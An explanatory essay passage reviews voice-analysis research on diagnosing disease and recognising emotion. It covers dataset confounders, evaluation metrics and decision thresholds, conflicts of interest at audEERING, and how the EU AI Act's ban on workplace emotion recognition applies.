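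Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 with a random split, as used in earlier studies. But most volunteers came through a national testing service that people normally used because they had symptoms. Infection and symptoms were therefore far more closely linked in the study than in the general population, so a system could do well by detecting any illness that affects the voice or breathing. Symptoms were a confounder, a factor that is linked to the diagnosis and also audible in the recording.

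To control for confounders, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. They matched each infected person with an uninfected one of the same gender and ten-year age band, recruited through the same channel and with the same answers on six symptom items, such as cough and sore throat. On this set, the network's AUC fell to 0.619. An SVM reached 0.60, so the more advanced network had little advantage once the confounders were controlled for.

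They also simulated use in the general population, assuming that 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A program that used only a questionnaire on symptoms and personal details reached an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for audio alone. Combining the two raised the AUC slightly, to 0.787.

The error in the promising results is partly the Closed World Fallacy. The uninfected group had too few people with coughs and sore throats, just as the Parkinson's experiments had nobody with dementia, so the comparisons were too easy. But a dataset can contain every relevant class and still be confounded, for example if the infected volunteers are younger than the rest. Matching the groups solves that problem, at least for the confounders a team has measured, but adding classes would not.

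Later work has found similar problems in datasets for other diseases. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease in a standard dataset almost perfectly from the silent parts of the recordings. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the test on five more clinical datasets. They measured performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives larger classes more weight. On one Parkinson's dataset, a classifier scored 0.71 from silence and 0.72 from the full recordings. On another, the scores were 0.52 and 0.87.

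Their depression result is harder to interpret. The classifier scored 0.67 on silence and 0.66 on full recordings, but only 24% of the speakers in that dataset were depressed. A program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with the same proportions, so the classifier may have learned nothing from either. Reporting UAR would have made this obvious. The clearest evidence comes from a dataset of people who stutter, where a classifier identified the recording site from silence alone with a score of 0.89. Differences between recording sites are therefore audible enough for the site to become a pseudo-proxy for a disease.

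Removing background noise from training recordings can make a system perform worse on new ones. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026), Alzheimer's detectors trained on denoised versions of a standard dataset did worse on independent recordings than detectors trained on the originals.

Matching patients and healthy speakers by age does not always remove the whole signal. In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026) re-examined a public dataset on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that becomes more common with age. The dataset's creators had described the two groups as matched to within five years of age, but eight of the 37 healthy speakers had no patient within that range. Kafentzis and Arvaniti drew new groups in which age predicted COPD no better than chance, and voice still distinguished patients from healthy speakers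 with an AUC of 0.717. With only about two dozen pairs, the plausible range was 0.55 to 0.86, and they could not rule out an effect of differences in recording conditions.

### What a score means for people

UAR has a limitation that matters as soon as a system leaves the laboratory, because it ignores how common a disease is. Take a test with a recall of 80% for both ill and healthy people, and therefore a UAR of 80%:

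| | Laboratory | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| **People tested** | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Ill** | 500 | 100 |
| **Ill people found** | 400 | 80 |
| **Healthy people wrongly flagged** | 100 | 1,980 |
| **Share of flagged people who are ill** | 80% | About 4% |

The test is as good as before, but there are now 99 healthy people for every ill one, and a fifth of the healthy people receive a false alarm. Accuracy would be even more misleading here, because a program that labels everyone "healthy" is 99% accurate in the screening group, compared with 80% for the test.

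Counts of people such as "80 of the 2,060 people flagged" are called natural frequencies. Batliner and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and recommend it because both the public and specialists from other fields can understand it. Whether a test is worth using also depends on what happens to the people it flags.

Batliner and colleagues also criticize p-values, which phonetics and clinical research often rely on. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. It is not the probability that a theory is true, and it depends heavily on the number of speakers. Researchers nevertheless tend to treat a value below 0.05 as sufficient for publication.

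An effect size measures how large the difference is. The best known, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures the spread within the groups. Two invented studies of voice pitch show how far effect size and p-value can diverge:

| | Speakers per group | Cohen's d | p-value | Correct guesses of a speaker's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large study** | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 51% |
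| **Small study** | 10 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 66% |

The large study's result easily passes the usual threshold, but it is almost useless for judging an individual. The small study's result does not pass, although its effect is large by Cohen's convention. The last column assumes that the two groups are the same size and that pitch is normally distributed with the same spread in both. Each guess depends on whether the voice is above or below the midpoint between the two group means. The share of correct guesses is then Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is also the UAR of a classifier that uses only pitch.

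The same effect can be expressed as a probability, which readers can follow without knowing statistics. If d is 0.8, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 71% of the time (Φ(d/√2)). Psychologists call this the common language effect size, and it equals the AUC.

An effect size reported alone can also mislead. With ten speakers per group, a d of 0.8 is compatible with anything from no difference to a difference twice that size, so Batliner and colleagues also ask for confidence intervals. They do not expect p-values to disappear soon. The American Psychological Association recommended effect sizes in 1999, and more than ten years later only half of the papers in one survey reported them. Batliner and colleagues propose that researchers first report effect sizes alongside p-values, and later base their arguments on the effect sizes.

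Even a well-chosen average can hide differences in individual results. In the two-class task on children's speech, the five best models under fixed settings scored within one percentage point of each other. But any two of them disagreed, on average, on 20% of the recordings, so the answer for those recordings depended on which model the team picked.

A system may give some speakers no useful answer. Batliner and colleagues borrow the terms "sheep" for people whom a system models well and "goats" for those whom it cannot model, often for unknown reasons. A UAR of 80% could mean that the system is right 80% of the time for everyone, or that it is always right for six speakers in ten and guesses for the other four.

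Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues looked for such differences by calculating a UAR for each speaker. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The average coefficient was 0.08 and 0.14 for the two tasks on children's speech, and 0.33 for the podcasts. On the podcasts, models with a higher overall UAR also tended to perform more equally across speakers, but on the children's speech newer and larger models tended to perform less equally.

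A low Gini coefficient does not rule out goats, however. In the example with six sheep and four goats, it is only 0.15, because even the goats score 50% by guessing. Researchers have to look at every speaker's score to find the goats.

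## Using voice analysis to make decisions about people

How well a system must perform depends on what people will do with its results. Batliner and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide what a system is for before judging whether it performs well enough.

### One decision or many

In a single instance decision, somebody acts immediately on a result about one person, whereas in monitoring and screening, people assess the results later and can allow for errors. Batliner and colleagues hold that identifying a defendant in court has to be perfect, but that a system assessing non-native or disordered speech only has to come close to the experts who normally do the job. They put this at a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

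Batliner, Hantke and Schuller's requirement of perfection is too strict if taken literally, because no kind of evidence is perfect. They accept that a court can use speaker identification as it uses other evidence, though not as if it were a fingerprint. A more workable version of their rule is that no court should decide a case on voice analysis alone.

The standard for speech assessment is achievable. audEERING's *What the voice reveals* (2026), a white paper from the company where Hantke and Schuller worked, describes a model that rates voice disorders on a clinical scale with five items, such as roughness and breathiness. On the company's own test data, the model's average agreement with the reference ratings was 0.81, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). The CCC is never higher than the ordinary correlation, because it also falls when ratings are consistently too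 high or too low.

Monitoring tolerates more errors because some of them cancel out. Suppose a system recognises a friendly tone in 70% of an agent's friendly calls. A manager who relies on a single call will misjudge a friendly agent 30% of the time. A manager who goes by the majority of 25 calls will be right about 98% of the time, provided the errors are independent. But if the system consistently misreads this agent's voice, it will make the same mistake on most calls, and the majority result will look reliable even though it is wrong.

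### Errors that weigh more than others

A system that makes no more errors than a human may still do more damage. Developers normally train and test systems on labels that give every error the same weight, so the error rate measures how often a system is wrong but not how serious its errors are.

Batliner and colleagues describe a game in which autistic children practise expressing emotions and a program judges their attempts. The program may reject a happy expression because it is weak, which is discouraging, or accept an angry one as happy, which teaches the child something that could cause trouble with other people. Suppose a therapist and the program each misjudge 10 of 100 attempts, and the second kind of error counts ten times as much as the first. If the therapist makes the second kind once and the program makes it six times, their weighted totals are 19 and 64, although both have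 an error rate of 10%.

The same caution applies to a claim Agile Robots (2025) made just after buying a majority stake in audEERING, that audEERING's technology measures emotional expression "at human level accuracy". On podcast speech, audEERING reports a CCC of 0.64 for valence, meaning how positive or negative a speaker sounds. A single human rating, picked at random, reached 0.66 against the average of all the raters. The claim is therefore fair for valence in a narrow sense, but the scores do not show which errors are serious. They also do not show what the speakers felt, because both the model and the single rating are compared with listeners' impressions.

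### A caller's anger and an agent's tone

A call centre can use almost the same software to alert a supervisor who can help when a caller sounds angry, or to decide whether to dismiss an agent who sounds unfriendly. Batliner and colleagues consider the first use mostly good and the second highly problematic, though they add that some callers may object to any monitoring of their emotions.

How certain the system should be before anyone acts on its output depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the caller is angry, *F* the harm of intervening when the caller is calm, and *M* the harm of ignoring an angry caller. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from intervening and *pM* from doing nothing, so the supervisor should step in when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring an angry caller is four times as bad as bothering a calm one, the supervisor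 should step in when the probability is more than 20%. If wrongly dismissing an agent is 99 times as bad as keeping an unfriendly one, the employer would need to be more than 99% certain that the agent is unfriendly.

Current systems are not stable enough for such certainty. When audEERING simulated a poor telephone line, its model assigned a different emotion to 17% of recordings, and an agent does not control the quality of the line. Coughs and sneezes also disturbed the ratings of valence, since the model could mistake them for laughter.

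A higher threshold reduces wrong dismissals, but the formula assumes that a correct result does no harm. Batliner and colleagues reject that assumption. An agent who really was irritated has still lost a job over an emotional state that the employer had no business measuring. The same holds for their other examples:

| Decision | Harm if the result is correct | Harm if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
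| **Employer dismisses an agent for an unfriendly tone** | The agent loses privacy and a job | The agent loses a job over a tone they did not have |
| **Insurer screens applicants' voices for disease** | An ill person cannot get cover | A healthy person cannot get cover |
| **Bank infers neighbourhood from accent** | A reliable borrower pays for where they live | The bank judges the borrower by somebody else's neighbourhood |

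Batliner and colleagues are more lenient about hiring than their doubts about the technology would suggest. They write that a voice-based personality test might at best do no more harm than a recruiter's likes and dislikes, provided it is one criterion among several. That comparison leaves out scale: an applicant whom one recruiter dislikes can try another company, but if many companies buy the same test, it will make the same mistakes about the applicant at each of them.

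### Whether the methods are neutral

Batliner and colleagues list good and bad uses in a table to illustrate that "methods themselves are neutral". Speaker identification can help convict a blackmailer, or a spouse can use it on secret recordings in a divorce case. For personnel selection, they list "personality scores" in both columns.

Critics of emotion recognition doubt that its methods are neutral in this way. Wong and colleagues object that emotion labels usually record how people sound to listeners, while many applications need to know how they feel. They also cite Boyd and Andalibi, who studied patent applications for emotion recognition at work. Many applicants treated a system's output as the truth about a person's inner state, good enough to inform decisions about hiring, firing or calling the police. In a survey they also cite, only 49% of people seeking help with their mental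 health favoured tools that predict risk, so even a well-meant use may be unwelcome.

Speaker identification can reasonably be called neutral, because a correct answer exists and the dispute is about who should have it. The description fits emotion recognition less well. A developer who sorts voices into angry, happy, neutral and sad decides which emotions count and whose opinion determines the right label before any customer chooses a use. Batliner, Hantke and Schuller come close to this view in a footnote on software that predicts sexual orientation from faces. They object to anyone doing this at all, because the prediction can stigmatise people whether or not it is correct.

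### Explaining a result to the person it affects

A job applicant who receives a low score without an explanation cannot contest it. If the employer explains that the voice was monotonous, the applicant can reply that they had a cold, or ask what monotony has to do with the job. Batliner and colleagues write that interpretation becomes more important in applications than in basic research, and they expect an expert in court to explain how the defendant was identified from a recording. They cite a 2017 European Parliament report, which recommended that people should always be able to learn the rationale for an AI-aided decision that substantially affects their lives.

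Batliner, Hantke and Schuller advise running a support vector machine, with a method that selects a small set of useful features, alongside or instead of a deep network. One such method, a wrapper, tries different sets and keeps the one that gives the best classifier performance. They also want features that phoneticians understand, such as pitch range, because automatic selection often leaves obscure ones. They say that explaining deep networks is a topic for research and that outsiders can only vary the input and observe how the output changes.

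This trial and error has proved more useful than they suggest. Jouaiti and Ma's test on the silent parts of recordings cast doubt on a purely medical explanation of some of the classifiers' scores, though it did not explain how the classifiers worked. Other tools mark the moments or frequencies in a recording that most influenced a network's output, but a listener must still guess whether the network responded to a tremor, a word or a hum in the room.

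A more promising approach is to have the system estimate something a human can check. audEERING says that in health care it predicts symptoms, such as hoarseness, rather than diseases, because hoarseness can have many causes. A doctor can listen to the patient and disagree with a rating for breathiness, but it is much harder to dispute a probability of disease. However, the ratings help explain only the last step, from symptoms to diagnosis, since they may still come from a deep network whose workings are hard to explain.

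### Lie detectors, personality tests and early diagnosis

Batliner and colleagues complain that people take companies' claims at face value. They ask for "truth-in-advertising", meaning that nobody should announce "we can detect X" without stating how representative the data were and how directly the measurement relates to X. They are especially concerned about three claims.

The first claim is that software can detect lies from the voice. Batliner, Hantke and Schuller cite Eriksson and Lacerda, whose 2007 article on such products is titled *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*. In the same year, Damphousse and colleagues reported a test in an Oklahoma jail. Two programs analysed arrestees' answers about recent drug use, and urine tests showed who had lied. The programs caught about 15% of the liars and wrongly flagged 8.5% of those who told the truth. Their unweighted average recall was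 therefore about 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test is old and covers only two products, but sellers who claim better results should have to demonstrate them.

Personality is harder to judge because it is unclear what the right answer is. In a 2012 research contest that Schuller and Batliner helped to organise, listeners rated the personalities of speakers they did not know from short radio clips. A system trained on such ratings can learn what impression a voice makes. This has some meaning, since recruiters form impressions too, but it does not show that an applicant is conscientious. Batliner, Hantke and Schuller's doubts are still justified for any company that sells these impressions as measurements of personality.

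Batliner, Hantke and Schuller reject the claim that a machine can predict Parkinson's from speech that the disease has not yet affected, and they doubt that a machine can detect what an expert cannot. Their scepticism needs a qualification, because measurements can pick up changes in speech before the usual diagnosis. Rusz and colleagues reported in 2021 that speech already differed slightly in people with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams and often develop Parkinson's or a related disease years later.

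This does not strictly contradict Batliner, Hantke and Schuller, because speech that has changed is no longer unaffected. They also accept that machines may improve at detecting the transition from typical to disordered speech, and mention all-night recordings of babies as a way to detect Rett syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, earlier. But a patient cares about how many years earlier the diagnosis comes, not whether the speech was already "affected". The better objection to a commercial early test is that slight differences between groups do not identify individuals, and other diseases can alter speech in similar ways.

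### The authors' company

Two of the three authors, Hantke and Schuller, worked for audEERING, a company in the business they were criticising. The accepted manuscript of the 2020 article lists the company as an affiliation for both, and the biographies name Schuller as its chief scientific officer. In the manuscript, Batliner and colleagues acknowledge European research grants but make no separate statement about conflicts of interest. The publisher changed the manuscript before publication, so the journal version may include one. Batliner and colleagues recommend the stricter reporting of clinical research, including conflicts of interest, as a model for their field.

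The company audEERING was already selling emotion detection. Spitch (2017), a Swiss speech technology firm, announced a joint product with audEERING for call centres that analysed the emotions of "the customer and/or employee", either live or afterwards for training and record-keeping. The announcement quoted Schuller, then audEERING's chief executive. In 2022, the headset maker Jabra launched Engage AI, call centre software built on audEERING's research, according to GN's *Jabra introduces unique AI software for improving customer and agent experience*.

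None of this shows that Batliner, Hantke and Schuller attacked competitors to protect their own sales. Neither the 2017 announcement nor the 2026 white paper offers lie detection, personality tests or the prediction of Parkinson's disease. Their warning about judging agents' friendliness even applied to a possible use of audEERING's technology. The tie is still relevant to their complaint that small companies keep their data and algorithms secret. audEERING has published openSMILE, the feature-extraction software that the article recommends as a baseline, but it says its public model for age and gender is inferior to the one it sells.

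The white paper also shows that the authors' advertising rule is hard to follow. audEERING reports performance by language, from 0.61 for Spanish to 0.89 for French and Bengali, and warns that the datasets differ in difficulty. It is less careful about drunkenness, where it proposes voice screening for workplaces and gives an unweighted average recall of 0.82 to 0.90 without the number of people tested. If recall were 90% for both drunk and sober workers, one sober worker in ten would fail the test.

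For Engage AI, audEERING reports that customers were more satisfied and calls were shorter when an agent's tone was in that agent's own top 10%. An agent probably sounds better when the customer is friendly and the problem is simple, so the comparison cannot show that the tone improved the call. Batliner and colleagues call confusing correlation with causation an elementary mistake.

### A checklist for applications

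*Ethical Awareness in Paralinguistics*, the 2023 article that Batliner and colleagues wrote with a larger group, turns general advice into a way of describing an application. It sorts applications by their data, design, type, users and subject area, and relates these to an "ethical grid" based on the four principles. The team then looks for combinations that are more or less critical. For a company that wants to score recorded job interviews, the questions might be:

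| Part of the description | Question for the company | More critical answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | What does the company keep? | The full recording, with the applicant's name |
| **Design** | Who acts on the score, and when? | The software rejects applicants at once |
| **Type of application** | What is the score for? | Selection, not interview practice |
| **Users and test set** | Did the test include people like the applicants? | No speakers with strong accents or speech disorders |
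| **Subject area** | What does the system infer? | Personality or health, not clarity of speech |

The next step is to apply the principles to the people affected. Autonomy matters if applicants cannot refuse the recording without losing their chance at the job, and justice matters if the system works less well for some accents. If a company gives the critical answer in every row, greater accuracy would not make the application acceptable.

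The method helps a team notice that risks add up. For example, a stored recording is more dangerous when the software also makes the decision. But the method sorts applications without setting a point at which the team must stop, and a company filling in its own table can understate the risks. The authors' affiliations included three companies, audEERING, Hume AI and Modality.AI, so the checklist came partly from the industry it would assess.

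### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Before then, Santalu had pointed out in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?* that the Act's definition of such systems was ambiguous.

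The European Commission's guidelines distinguish between a call centre's customers and its agents, much as the 2020 article did. A company may track the customers' emotions but not the agents'. The two are hard to separate when both voices are on the same call, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* concludes that companies need safeguards to keep the system from detecting workers' emotions.

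The guidelines make an exception for training. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that an employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship. It also notes that the exception is not in the Act itself. Since the guidelines do not bind the courts, a company that relies on the exception takes a legal risk.

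That matters for products such as Engage AI, which gives agents feedback on their tone. The promotional text *Introducing Jabra Engage AI* calls it fully compliant with the Act. Whether a particular call centre's use of it complies depends on whether "tone" counts as emotion and on who sees the results. Jabra also plans to add a scorecard after each call in early 2027. A score that checks only whether agents follow a script raises no issue under the ban, but a score that included emotional tone and influenced promotion would raise one.

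Much of computational paralinguistics falls outside the prohibition. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice, so it excludes software that finds anger only in the wording of an email. Personality is not an emotion, so the ban does not clearly cover the hiring tests that Batliner and colleagues doubted most. The Act classifies recruitment AI and any emotion recognition it does not prohibit as high-risk. Both are subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.
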